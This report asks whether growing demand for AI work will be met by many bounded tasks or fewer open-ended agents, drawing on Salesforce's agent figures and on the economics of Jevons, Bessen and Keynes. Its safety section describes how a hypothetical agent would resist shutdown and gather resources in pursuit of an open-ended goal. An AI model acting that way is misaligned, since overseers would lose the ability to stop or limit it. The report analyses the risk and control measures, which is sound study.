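# Unlimited total demand for AI work, met by many limited tasks

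## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are software systems that carry out work with some independence, planning steps, operating other programs and responding to the results. Most run on large language models. Any one job that a business or individual gives an agent can reach a point where further effort adds nothing that anyone wants, but people may always want more jobs done. Developers and their customers could meet that open-ended demand with many agents on limited jobs, or with fewer agents on larger, more ambitious ones. Which of these happens depends partly on economics, and it matters for safety because much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue open-ended goals.

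Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, saw a small version of this after it put AI agents on its own help portal in 2025. In *AI's next act*, a Fortune commentary that relies on company figures, Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) report that the agents handled 3 million support conversations in just over a year, and that the support caseload fell by 8 per cent, or more than 170,000 cases, while the number of customers grew. Each case could be finished, after which nobody wanted more work on it, however cheap. A customer who has regained access to an account, for example, needs no more help with that complaint.

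The company then found other work for agents. Its sales staff had always ignored the least promising enquiries, which employees called "sawdust". According to Salesforce, Marc Benioff, the chief executive, estimated that about 100 million of them had gone unanswered over 25 years because the firm did not have enough people to call back. An agent began writing to hundreds of thousands of these contacts, and Ferrazzi and Smith credit it with a part in more than 3,200 sales opportunities. They write that other companies are now trying to keep in touch with customers who rarely respond, find small extra sales and revive contacts that went quiet years ago. Most of this work was too expensive for people to do, but cheaper labour made it affordable. Economists use the term "Jevons paradox" for cases where cheaper use of a resource raises its total consumption.

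### Three claims that run together

A reader could take from the Salesforce case that AI work will grow as an ever longer list of small jobs. That conclusion rests on a chain of three claims:

1. Each task saturates. Past some point, people want no more effort on it.
2. Total wants do not saturate. As some tasks end, people think of others.
3. Growth in AI work therefore comes as more tasks and not as larger ones.

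Economists have long believed that each single want has a limit but that wants in general do not. Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, wrote of "an endless variety of wants" and, in the same sentence, of "a limit to each separate want". In his example, a person who buys ten pounds of tea a year at two shillings a pound might not care to use more than thirty pounds a year if it were free. Thirty pounds is that person's point of satiation, the amount beyond which they want no more. Marshall applied this limit to someone whose tastes stay fixed, a condition that people often leave out. He thought that, over time, ambition and avarice are often insatiable.

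Neither belief says anything about how big a task is. Suppose N is the number of tasks that people give to AI systems and s is their average size, in hours of skilled human work. The total amount of AI work is then

W = N × s.

If total wants never run out, W can keep growing. If each task saturates, each is complete at some finite size. But W can grow tenfold because N does or because s does, and a finite size may still be enormous. Suppose a company has 100,000 neglected sales contacts that need twenty minutes each. A manager could treat them as 100,000 separate jobs, or tell one agent to find 500 buyers among them by December and leave the method to the agent. Either way, the work is finite and may take about 33,000 hours. But the single large assignment takes much longer to finish than any of the separate jobs, and it leaves far more decisions to one system. So the claim about more tasks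 does not follow from the other two. It needs separate evidence about what makes large assignments cheaper or more expensive than small ones.

Salesforce has both added agents for more kinds of jobs and extended what an agent can do. At its conference in September 2026, it presented ready-made agents for customer help, staff questions, shopping, supply chains and sales. ITWeb's *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption* (2026) reports that the company described its approach as starting with an agent for a specific job and then equipping that agent for more complex work. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same month's release included a runtime (the software that keeps an agent going) for pursuing goals over weeks instead of single chats.

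The company's headline numbers also don't separate the two kinds of growth. It counts "Agentic Work Units", each nominally one discrete task. Constellation Research's *Salesforce's Agentic Work Unit* (2026) gave a cumulative total of 2.4 billion in February. By September the total was 7 billion, with 3.2 billion from the second quarter, according to the Indonesian news report *Salesforce Kenalkan Agen AI Teranyar, Dirancang untuk Tangani Beragam Pekerjaan*. This growth could come from more small tasks or from longer ones, because Salesforce's *What is an Agentic Work Unit (AWU)?* also counts a processed prompt or a single use of a tool as a unit. An agent that spends three weeks on one goal would generate a great many units.

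### Bounded and ambitious agents

A *bounded task* is a job with a stated result, a limit on time and resources, and a point at which more effort is no longer wanted. A *bounded agent* is an AI system that receives only bounded tasks, however capable it is. An *ambitious agent* is an AI system with a broad or open-ended objective, a long time to pursue it, and wide discretion over means. *Total demand* is the amount of AI work that people want across all uses. Marshall used the phrase for everyone's combined demand for a single good, such as tea, but here it combines demand for different kinds of AI work. It does not mean total spending in an economy, as it would in macroeconomics.

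Earlier writing on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, also contrasts the two sorts of agent. *Task AGI* contrasts a system that follows a series of limited human orders with a "Sovereign", Nick Bostrom's name for one that acts on its own to pursue long-term goals in the world. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any task people routinely do.) Eric Drexler's "AI service" is also limited, since it delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time.

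These definitions describe the assignment, so the same model can be a bounded agent on one task and an ambitious one on the next. They don't specify how closely anyone supervises the work, and a bounded agent may run for hours unsupervised. The wording of an order can also turn a bounded agent into an ambitious one without making the job sound any grander. *The advantage of not being open ended* compares a chess puzzle, where the solver is finished once it finds the quickest mate, with the instruction "Improve this chess program as much as you can." The words "as much as you can" remove the stopping point, so a capable program that received the instruction might reasonably begin by improving its own ability to improve programs.

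### Four kinds of limit

People who call a task limited may mean any of four things. A limit on *scope* sets which part of the world the task concerns. A limit on *resources* sets the money, materials, computing power and access that the agent may use. A limit on *time* sets when the work must stop. A limit on *how hard the agent pursues the target* sets what level of success or certainty is enough. An agent can have some of these limits without the others, and the missing ones are easy to overlook.

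Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a site that explains AI alignment, shows this with the sorcerer's apprentice from the Disney film. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it pours until the workshop floods. Suppose Mickey had set a deadline of 1 pm. The broomstick's goal could then be written as a score, U, which is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by the deadline and 0 otherwise. This goal looks limited because it concerns one cauldron, has a deadline, and has a maximum score of 1.

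The workshop still floods if the broomstick maximises its *expected* score, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. The broomstick can never be certain that it is full, because its cameras might be faulty or its memory wrong. Suppose the first filling brings the probability to 0.99, another bucket brings it to 0.999, and one more brings it to 0.9999. The gains shrink quickly but stay above zero. U subtracts nothing for water or effort, so the broomstick always prefers to add another bucket.

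| Kind of limit | The broomstick's order |
|---|---|
| Scope | One cauldron |
| Time | Before 1 pm |
| Resources | None |
| How hard it pursues the target | None: any gain in certainty is worth any effort |

In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Mickey wanted only one cauldron of water, but the broomstick kept fetching more after it was full. Satiation, as economists study it, is a property of the person who wants the work done, and the system that does the work does not automatically acquire it.

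Arbital's remedy is a rule under which the broomstick accepts any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, carries it out and then does no more. An agent that settles for "good enough" in this way is called a satisficer. The rule removes the endless series of slightly better plans, but flooding the workshop also scores above 0.95, so the rule permits the flood without favouring it. It also doesn't restrict what the broomstick does after 1 pm. A cap on resources has a different flaw, because a maximising broomstick with a ration of ten buckets uses all ten and has a reason to look for an eleventh.

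Developers already write some of these limits down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, requires an agreed "scope of autonomy" for work that involves many steps. In one example, an assistant about to book a business trip to London proposes a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the reservations. OpenAI suggests recording such terms in fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, and it wants every scope to include a shutdown timer. These terms cover scope, resources and time, but there is no field for how much certainty is enough. The closest provision is a general rule that actions should be proportionate to the objective, which is much harder for a monitoring program to check than a spending cap. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document prescribes.

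### Why open-ended goals are a safety concern

An agent with an open-ended goal can always do better by its own measure, and more money, computing power or influence would usually help. It therefore has a reason to acquire them even though the goal doesn't mention them. It also has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can achieve nothing more once it is off. This is called instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for a very wide range of ends. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom and classes most of the proposed means, including resources, information and keeping one's options open, as power-seeking.

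A bounded goal can give an agent the same reasons to stay on and acquire resources as an ambitious one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", and fetching coffee is a very limited task. An agent that settles for good enough no longer has that reason to stay on once the coffee arrives. An agent that wants maximal certainty can always check again, and better sensors, more computing power and protection from interruption would all make its checking more reliable.

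Researchers disagree about how strongly these reasons would influence a real system. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, considers an agent whose desires are picked at random. He finds some bias in its choices, but concludes that we should not think it more likely than not to promote its own survival or gain resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines a mathematical argument by Turner and colleagues. In their models, an agent cannot leave the shutdown state, so entering it closes off every other option, and the best policy for most goals avoids it. The paper objects that Turner and colleagues go from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources without much argument, and that agents would disempower humanity only if they saw this as necessary for staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise finds that the argument needs substantial extra assumptions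 to support a forecast of catastrophe.

These objections weaken the claim that almost any goal leads to a grab for power. They are less effective against the case considered here, because customers do not pick goals at random. A firm that tells an agent to increase revenue as far as possible has chosen a goal for which extra resources are nearly always useful. This gives the agent a reason to seek them, though prohibitions or the risk of discovery may outweigh it. OpenAI's rules forbid a model to pursue self-preservation or the accumulation of resources as ends in themselves, but let it consider both where they are strictly instrumental to following its instructions. Instrumental convergence is an argument about means, so the ban on such ends does not answer it. The relevant rules are the shutdown timer and a separate ban on acquiring resources without explicit authorisation.

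If demand for AI work mostly took the form of bounded tasks, fewer systems would have a lasting reason to gather power. Yudkowsky adds in *Limited AGI* that limited tasks may need only limited abilities, though he expects pressure towards greater ability to arise in many parts of a system, and designers would have to address each one. Limited agents could also pose a risk together that inspecting them individually would miss. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most safety methods assume one powerful system, whereas general ability might first appear in a network of limited agents that pass work to one another.

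The report first covers how demand for one good grows and then runs out, why demand for goods in general has not, and what buyers did as AI work became cheaper. It then covers the size of tasks, the cost of dividing work among many agents, and the forecasts of billions of them. Next it discusses markets and companies, which already pursue open-ended aims through people in limited roles, and proposals to build general ability from limited AI services. It then compares the risks, which depend on which of these arrangements people are likely to build.

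## How demand for one thing grows and then saturates

The idea that total consumption of a resource can rise when it becomes cheaper to use goes back to a Victorian worry about coal, which powered British industry. In *The Coal Question*, William Stanley Jevons (1865) argued that Britain burned so much coal because it had learned to use it efficiently. Many people expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make the supply last longer as the best seams ran low, which Jevons called "wholly a confusion of ideas".

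Jevons calculated the coal used by a branch of industry with a formula much like W = N × s, multiplying the number of works by the average tons each one burns. If ironmasters find a way to make a ton of pig iron with less coal, their profits rise and attract capital. New furnaces open, the price of pig iron falls, and buyers want more of it. Eventually, he argued, the extra furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saves. Where this doesn't happen within one trade, progress in that trade still stimulates others that burn coal.

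Jevons's main example was the steam engine. Thomas Savery's early version let steam act directly on the water it was pumping, which wasted so much heat that the engine was too expensive to use. As Jevons put it, "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Newcomen, Smeaton and Watt each cut the waste, and in under a century the work that engines got from a bushel of coal rose ten- or fifteenfold. Engines spread to mines, mills and waterworks. Between 1800 and the 1860s, by Jevons's count, Britain's population about doubled and its coal consumption grew more than eightfold.

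### When efficiency raises total use

Whether a more efficient engine saves coal depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy for each one per cent fall in price. Suppose engineers make engines e times as efficient, so that a ton of coal does e times as much work. If coal costs the same per ton and competition passes the whole saving on to buyers, the price of the work falls to 1/e of what it was. With a constant elasticity η, buyers then want e^η times as much work. Each unit of work needs only 1/e as much coal, so coal use changes by a factor of

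e^η ÷ e = e^(η − 1).

Coal use rises if the elasticity is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and stays the same if it is exactly 1. Spending on the work changes by the same factor, because buyers take e^η times as much at 1/e of the price. For a tenfold gain in efficiency, and so a tenfold fall in price, the results are:

| Elasticity | Quantity of work | Coal use, and spending on the work | Rebound |
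|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 340% |

Rebound is the share of the expected saving that extra use cancels. A tenfold gain in efficiency would save 90 per cent of the coal if nobody changed their habits. At an elasticity of 0.5, it saves 68 per cent, so extra use cancels about a quarter of the expected saving. Rebound above 100 per cent is the Jevons paradox, which energy economists also call backfire. For very small improvements, rebound equals the elasticity.

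People often assume an elasticity without noticing. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) describe an "efficiency optimist", who expects a 10 per cent gain in efficiency to cut energy use by 10 per cent, and a "lazy economist", who expects no change because the price of energy hasn't moved. The optimist has assumed an elasticity of zero and the economist an elasticity of one. The same arithmetic applies to tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. A tenfold fall in their price raises total spending only if the elasticity is above one.

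Jevons's most dramatic figures come from Scottish ironmasters, who cut the coal used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount while their total coal consumption rose tenfold. If efficiency alone explained this, demand for iron must have been very responsive to price, with an elasticity of about 3. The elasticity would have been even higher if coal was only part of the cost of iron, since the price would then have fallen less. Some of the growth presumably came from the spread of railways and factories and a rising population, which would have increased demand for iron even at the old price. Jevons described a real mechanism, but his figures don't separate its effect from that of other changes in the Scottish economy.

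### Three kinds of rebound

The formula covers only *direct* rebound, in which people use more of the thing that has become cheaper. Someone with an efficient light bulb may leave it on longer. They may also spend the money they save on a flight, and the fuel for that flight is *indirect* rebound. *Economy-wide* rebound comes from the changes in prices, incomes and investment that follow when a whole country has cheaper light. Jevons's argument about iron furnaces mostly concerned direct rebound, while his remark that progress in one trade stimulates others concerned the other two kinds. A small direct rebound is therefore evidence against only part of what he claimed.

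Measured rebounds vary widely, even for the same service. Among the estimates Fouquet and Pearson collect, mostly from around 2000, Greening and colleagues put the rebound for household lighting at 5 to 20 per cent, while Roy put it at 50 to 200 per cent for poor rural households in India. The difference makes sense if the Indian households had many dark hours they would have paid to light at a lower price, while richer households already lit the rooms they used. Most modern studies have found that efficiency reduces energy use, but by less than engineers would expect. Ayres and colleagues suggested that radical inventions such as the steam engine have large rebounds and that refinements to existing machines have small ones. If so, the studies of bulbs and appliances may be a poor guide to the effects of a new general-purpose technology.

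### Three centuries of British lighting

The elasticity of demand for one service can also change a lot over time. Fouquet and Pearson reconstructed the price and consumption of artificial light in Britain from records of candles, gas, kerosene and electricity. They measured the light itself, in lumen-hours, because a household wants a lit room and doesn't care how much fuel it takes. A wax candle gives about 13 lumens and a sixty-watt incandescent bulb about 700. The elasticities here are averages for the decade beginning in each year.

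| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours (£, 2000 prices) | Light per person (thousand lumen-hours a year) | Price elasticity | Income elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 8,000 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 1850 | 2,600 | 13 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1900 | 250 | 255 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 1950 | 18 | 3,100 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2000 | 2.5 | 13,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The price of artificial light fell more than 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, and total consumption rose about 40,000-fold, partly because the population grew. Consumption per person rose about 12,000-fold. In 1800 the average person used about as much artificial light in a year as one wax candle gives in 85 hours. By 2000 the average person used roughly as much as two sixty-watt bulbs give when left on day and night.

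Price elasticity peaked at about 1.7 in the 1860s. Income elasticity, the percentage rise in use for each one per cent rise in income, peaked at about 3.5 in the 1890s. Fouquet and Pearson link the surge to gas lighting, which the growing middle class could afford from the 1840s, and to kerosene, which reached poorer homes from the 1860s. They also suggest that a little light helps people finish their chores, but above some threshold it lets them work, study and meet friends after dark, so cheaper light opened up activities that had hardly existed before. By about 1950 those activities were ordinary, and people responded less to further price falls.

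The exact dates of the peaks are uncertain because Fouquet and Pearson estimated elasticities over overlapping fifty-year periods and then averaged them. They also dropped some results from around 1850 to 1870 because the income elasticities were large and negative, which they could not explain. They concede that the elasticities may be artefacts of their methods.

A simpler calculation also shows the decline. If income and price elasticities had both been 1 throughout, light use per person would have risen a little under 60-fold in the nineteenth century and about 500-fold in the twentieth. It actually rose about 220-fold in the nineteenth century and about 50-fold in the twentieth, even though the price fell further in the twentieth.

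An elasticity of 0.6 is still well short of satiation, which would require an elasticity of zero. Each fall in price led people to use more light, but around 1900 greater efficiency began to save energy on balance, other things being equal.

### Bessen's model of cloth, steel and cars

James Bessen, an economist at Boston University's law school, has tried to explain why elasticities fall. He began with the puzzle that productivity in the American textile and steel industries grew at similar rates in the nineteenth century and the late twentieth, but employment rose in the first period and collapsed in the second. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from more than 300,000 to 16,000 in mills that wove broad cloth, and from more than 500,000 to 100,000 in the primary steel industry.

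*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) starts from the French engineer Jules Dupuit's 1844 idea that people value the same good differently in different uses. When stone becomes cheaper, its existing buyers benefit, and others begin to use it in place of brick or to pave roads. Similarly, a consumer would pay a very high price for a first set of clothes, but would buy cloth for curtains only when it is fairly cheap. At any price p, a consumer buys cloth for every use worth more than p to them.

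Let F(p) be the share of all possible cloth use that is worth less than p. Demand, as a share of its maximum, is then

D(p) = 1 − F(p).

If f(p) is the density of uses worth almost exactly p, and wages stay fixed, the elasticity is

η = p × f(p) ÷ (1 − F(p)).

When a price falls, the percentage by which demand grows depends on how many new uses the lower price adds, compared with the uses people already buy for. When cloth is expensive, people buy very little, so a few new uses increase demand by a large percentage. Once cloth is cheap, people already buy it for most of their uses, and the few that remain barely raise the total.

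To see how this affects jobs, suppose a village could use at most 100 yards of cloth, with the value of a yard falling evenly from £10 for the most valuable use to nothing for the least. Labour is the only cost, at £1 an hour, so a yard that takes nine hours to make sells for £9.

| Price per yard | Yards sold | Hours of work | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| £9 | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| £5 | 50 | 250 | 1 |
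| £1 | 90 | 90 | 0.11 |

As the price falls from £9 to £5, each yard needs a little over half as much labour, but the village buys five times as many yards, so employment rises. From £5 to £1, the labour in each yard falls by four fifths but sales don't double, so employment returns to where it began. As with Jevons's coal, a one per cent rise in productivity changes the amount of labour by roughly η − 1 per cent, so jobs grow while the elasticity η is above 1 and shrink once it is below.

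Cotton followed this pattern. In an article for a general audience, Bessen writes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothing, much of it made from cloth that families slowly wove at home. Over that century, American output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as much labour. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full wardrobes and also used cloth for curtains and upholstery. Prices kept falling, but people had little use for more cloth.

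Bessen fitted the model to consumption data for three industries and obtained what he calls "very rough" elasticities:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

His curves follow the data closely, but a close fit is easier to get when consumption and productivity both rise for most of the period. The same curves, adjusted for population, imports and working hours, also roughly reproduce the rise and fall of employment in each industry, which is more impressive. They fit less well when something outside the model affected employment. During the Second World War, car factories employed more people than he estimated, and after 1995, when foreign competition grew, textile mills employed fewer.

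Bessen's model assumes a maximum level of demand, so it cannot show that demand for every good must run out. It does show that the elasticity can pass from above 1 to below 1 as demand grows toward that maximum. This result depends on how value is distributed across uses. Bessen proves it for four common distributions: the normal, lognormal, exponential and uniform. It does not hold if the values follow a power law, with a long tail of extremely valuable uses, because the elasticity then stays the same at every price until the least valuable use is affordable. Economists had also seen elasticities decline before. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen credits Zevin with noting such cases in 1971, but says that earlier scholars attributed them to the particular circumstances of the time.

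The model also doesn't specify how large each use is. Bessen measures demand in yards of cloth, so a thousand one-yard handkerchiefs and a single thousand-yard sail add the same amount if people value the cloth equally in both. A falling price brings in new uses, but the theory doesn't imply that they are small.

Bessen tested the idea on computers in *Automation and Jobs* (2017), an earlier version of the work. He reasoned that demand for manufactured goods is now less elastic, on average, than demand for other things, so computers should benefit employment more outside manufacturing. He found that from 1984 to 2007, greater computer use was associated with significant job losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in jobs elsewhere. These results match the model's prediction, but they are only modest support for it, because the test compares two broad groups of industries that differ in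 many ways, and Bessen inferred the difference in elasticity from his historical cases. The main evidence for the theory still comes from three American industries.

### Different goods, different dates

Employment in the three industries also peaked at very different times, with car making peaking nearly a century after textiles. Bessen links the start of each boom to an invention: the power loom in 1814, the Bessemer steel process in 1856 and Ford's assembly line in 1913. How fast an industry automates affects how quickly it moves through this cycle, but whether it gains or loses jobs at a given moment depends on how many worthwhile uses of its product people still cannot afford.

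Cheaper supply therefore does not always raise total use. Even Jevons made an exception for household coal, which he put at up to a third of the total, because he thought families that burned less of it would mostly leave the rest in the ground for later generations. In effect, he took the elasticity of demand to be close to zero for home heating and well above one for industrial power. In 1936 Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal consumption "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

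Unmet demand can vary between tasks within a single company. Salesforce probably had little unmet demand for customer support but a lot for following up with neglected sales contacts. Bessen expects AI to increase employment in industries with large unmet demand, as long as it automates only part of the work, and to reduce employment where demand is nearly met. He limits this forecast to ten or twenty years, partly because markets where demand is elastic today may be saturated by then.

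Bessen and Jevons both treat new products separately. Bessen notes that an invention can create goods that people did not want before, which changes the distribution of uses. Jevons wrote that Britain could not go on doubling the length of its railways or the size of its ships, because every kind of enterprise meets an "elastic obstacle" that people can push back only with increasing difficulty. He thought new applications of coal, however, were "of an unlimited character". The histories of light, cloth, steel and cars support his claim that each kind of enterprise meets growing resistance, but they cannot settle whether new applications are unlimited, because each history follows a single good.

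## Why total wants have not been satisfied

The best-known forecast that total wants would largely be satisfied came from the British economist John Maynard Keynes. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that within a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high. He thought humanity might by then have solved its "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, or come close, if there were no important wars and no important growth in population.

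Keynes divided needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever the situation of others, and relative needs, which they feel only if meeting them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level. He thought absolute needs might soon be satisfied, in the sense that people would rather devote any further energy to non-economic ends. This is a weaker condition than satiation, since someone who will not work for more goods may still accept them for free.

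Keynes also predicted a fifteen-hour working week. He thought most people would need some work to be contented, so society should share out whatever jobs were left, and three hours a day would be "quite enough to satisfy the old Adam in most of us!" He based the fifteen hours on people's habit of working, not on a calculation of the labour that production would need.

### Income and hours since 1930

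Keynes was right about income. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) gives figures for Britain, which grew more slowly than most rich countries. The weekly hours here are a year's work divided by 52, so they reflect holidays and part-time jobs.

| Year | Hours per week | Real income per person (1931 = 100) | Real consumption per person (1931 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 46.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1951 | 42.2 | 143 | 119 |
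| 1971 | 35.2 | 247 | 187 |
| 1991 | 33.1 | 377 | 317 |
| 2011 | 31.6 | 515 | 468 |

Income more than doubled in each half of this period, but hours fell by 24 per cent in the first forty years and by only 10 per cent in the next forty. Consumption grew by almost half in the last twenty years of the table, with no sign of levelling off.

Working hours in the United States hardly fell after 1970. In Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), a collection of economists' replies to the essay, Joseph Stiglitz reports that Americans of working age averaged 24 hours a week in 1970 and 25 in 2004, as more women took paid jobs. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (2020), Boppart and Krusell consider post-war America an exception. They find that across countries and over the long run, hours fall by a little under 0.5 per cent a year, which halves them in about 150 years. In France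 and Germany, hours fell by about 1 per cent a year after the war, according to the World Economic Forum's *How much will you work in the future?* (2016). A 47-hour week would take about 250 years to shrink to 15 hours at 0.45 per cent a year, but about 115 years at the French and German rate, so Keynes's forecast was not absurdly fast for those two countries.

### Why higher pay need not shorten the week

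A higher wage affects working hours in two opposite ways. It makes people richer, so they can afford more free time (the income effect). It also raises the pay they give up for each hour off, which encourages them to work more (the substitution effect). Hours fall only when the income effect is stronger.

An invented example shows how much stronger it would have to be. Suppose people start with a 47-hour week and hourly pay rises eightfold. If hours fall by ν per cent for each one per cent rise in pay, then

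new hours = 47 × 8^(−ν).

| ν | Hours per week | Weekly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 8 times |
| 0.08 | 40 | 6.8 times |
| 0.55 | 15 | 2.6 times |

Crafts's figures for Britain imply a value of about 0.2, if the share of people in work stayed the same and pay rose in line with output per hour. The table also shows that people who choose a fifteen-hour week take most of their gain as time. For their weekly earnings to rise eightfold as well, their hourly pay would have to rise about 25-fold.

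Economic theory does not settle which effect wins. Becker and Rayo, also writing in *Revisiting Keynes*, point to a common formula for preferences, called Cobb-Douglas, in which the two cancel exactly. Suppose someone has T waking hours a week and puts a weight a on consumption and 1 − a on leisure (strictly, on the logarithm of each). If they earn w an hour and also have an unearned income of y a week, they choose to work

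h = aT − (1 − a) × y ÷ w.

Without unearned income, this person, with 112 waking hours a week and a weight of 0.42, works 47 hours at any wage. If they also receive dividends worth 55 hours' pay, they work only 15. Becker and Rayo think Keynes went wrong because he took the English gentlemen of his day as a guide to the future. Gentlemen lived mainly on land and investments, so little offset the income effect for them, but most later high earners have to work for their money. Becker and Rayo consider it a fair approximation that the income and substitution effects on hours have cancelled exactly since 1960. Boppart and Krusell's longer record suggests that the income effect is slightly stronger.

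Keynes's forecast that working hours would fall by two thirds was reasonable if wants have a ceiling. Ohanian built a model in which households have a "bliss point", a level of consumption beyond which they want no more, and fitted it to the fall in American hours between 1889 and 1929. In the model, hours fall a further 54 per cent by 2029, which is not far from Keynes's forecast. Actual hours in America and Britain were higher when Ohanian wrote than thirty years earlier. This counts against a fixed ceiling, though other things also influence how long people work.

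### New goods and rising standards

One explanation is that people found new things to want. Leijonhufvud reports that American households spent 25.7 per cent of their budgets on food in 1930 and 13.7 per cent in 2000, while the share for medical care rose from 3.4 to 15.2 per cent. As with Bessen's cloth, demand for an old necessity grew slowly, and people spent more of their money on other things. Becker and Rayo give washing machines, television, computers and mobile phones as further examples, and they see no limit to the demand for a longer and healthier life. Part of the rise in the medical share may reflect higher prices rather than demand for more treatment.

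Free time can increase demand for goods. Jörg Bibow suggests that people's hobbies may now cost more than the contemplation and conversation Keynes had in mind, according to a summary of his paper in Holt's *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"* (2024).

Robert Frank thinks Keynes made relative needs look less important than they are by defining them as a wish to feel superior. Frank agrees that few people have that wish, but he argues that people judge quality by comparison even when they have no interest in outdoing anyone. In his chapter, he describes an acquaintance who liked his new Lexus for its quiet engine and the feel of its interior, and who neither knew nor cared what his neighbours drove. When Frank asked him to imagine his previous car in 1935, the man agreed that its engine would have seemed unbelievably quiet then, because his standard of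 quiet had risen as the cars around him became quieter.

Becker and Rayo argue that people also compare what they have with what they had before, so even absolute needs such as food become partly relative. If so, wants can grow without end, either because people want new kinds of things or because they want more work put into the things they already buy. Frank's bicycle enthusiast, for example, still wants one bicycle, but the best version cost $14,210 when Frank wrote.

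Frank's argument rests mostly on examples like these, but he also offers some indirect evidence from saving. The American household saving rate fell from the mid-1980s onward and turned negative in 2005, even though most income gains had gone to top earners, who save more. He suggests that other people spent more to keep up with the best-paid members of their own group. Easier borrowing could also have lowered saving.

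Stiglitz examines an extreme case in which people care only about how their consumption compares with others'. Higher pay then doesn't shorten hours. If all wages double, an extra hour of work buys twice as much, but everyone else also has twice as much, so the hour improves a person's position by the same amount as before. Everyone consumes more and feels no better off. Stiglitz concedes that this does not explain why Americans would care more about their relative position than Europeans do.

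### Work, inequality and institutions

People may also work long hours for reasons other than wanting more goods. Freeman, in *Why Do We Work More than Keynes Expected?*, argues that many people value work for itself. In surveys, unemployment makes people unhappier than low income does, and many Americans volunteer for charities without pay. Valuing work for itself could explain why few people would choose a fifteen-hour week, though Stiglitz doubts that people take jobs of drudgery or backbreaking labour because they enjoy them. To the extent that Freeman is right, long hours are weaker evidence of endless wants, because someone may stay at work for the company of colleagues.

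Freeman puts more weight on inequality. When promotion brings a large raise, working an extra hour may bring a large reward, so people compete to work longer. He reports that people work longer hours in advanced countries with wider pay gaps, and in American occupations with wider pay gaps. In the past the poor worked longer than the rich, but by the late twentieth century better-paid Americans worked longer than lower-paid ones.

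Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* gives a different account of inequality, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. On this view, many people never had the choice that Keynes imagined. Stiglitz supports this with the finding that the median wage of American men in their thirties was lower in 2004 than in 1974. Stagnant pay may explain why poorer workers did not cut their hours, but it cannot explain why the best-paid worked the most. Keynes also did not discuss poor countries, where even basic needs were far from met. Stiglitz notes that about half the world's people still lived on less than two dollars a day in the 2000s.

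Institutions also affect how much of their productivity gains people take as free time. In 1970 the French worked almost exactly as many hours per person as Americans. By 2000 they worked a third less, although they produced slightly more per hour. Freeman attributes the difference to unions and laws that limit hours in continental Europe, while Edward Prescott, an American economist, attributed it to high taxes on labour. Stiglitz objects that Scandinavians work longer than people in much of the rich world, despite higher taxes and stronger unions.

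Stiglitz suggests that how much people work depends partly on coordination. A day off is worth more to a couple if they can spend it together. If each of them takes one day off at random in a month of 21 working days, they have a 1 in 21 chance of choosing the same day. If the whole country takes August off, they have that time off together. Two countries with similar wants could therefore have very different working lives.

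Competition can reverse cuts in working hours. In 2006 the German union IG Metall agreed to lengthen the working week at Volkswagen from 29 hours to 33 or 34 without extra pay, and in return the company promised to keep production in Germany.

### Leisure over a lifetime

Crafts argues that Keynes's critics have looked at the wrong measure. Weekly working hours leave out the years after work, and British men now live much longer and spend much longer in retirement. At 1931 rates of death and retirement, a 20-year-old man could expect 4.7 years of retirement, compared with 16.4 years at 2011 rates.

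To compare this with Keynes's essay, Crafts had to guess what Keynes would have assumed about a whole lifetime. Crafts used a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the death rates of 1961, which are close to what experts in the 1930s predicted.

| Expected hours from age 20 | Leisure and unpaid work | Paid work |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 172,675 | 102,577 |
| 2011 | 276,522 | 70,612 |
| Keynes's forecast, extended to a lifetime | 260,280 | 39,673 |

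Time away from paid work rose by 60 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in the extended forecast. On this measure, Britain had passed Keynes's target by 2011.

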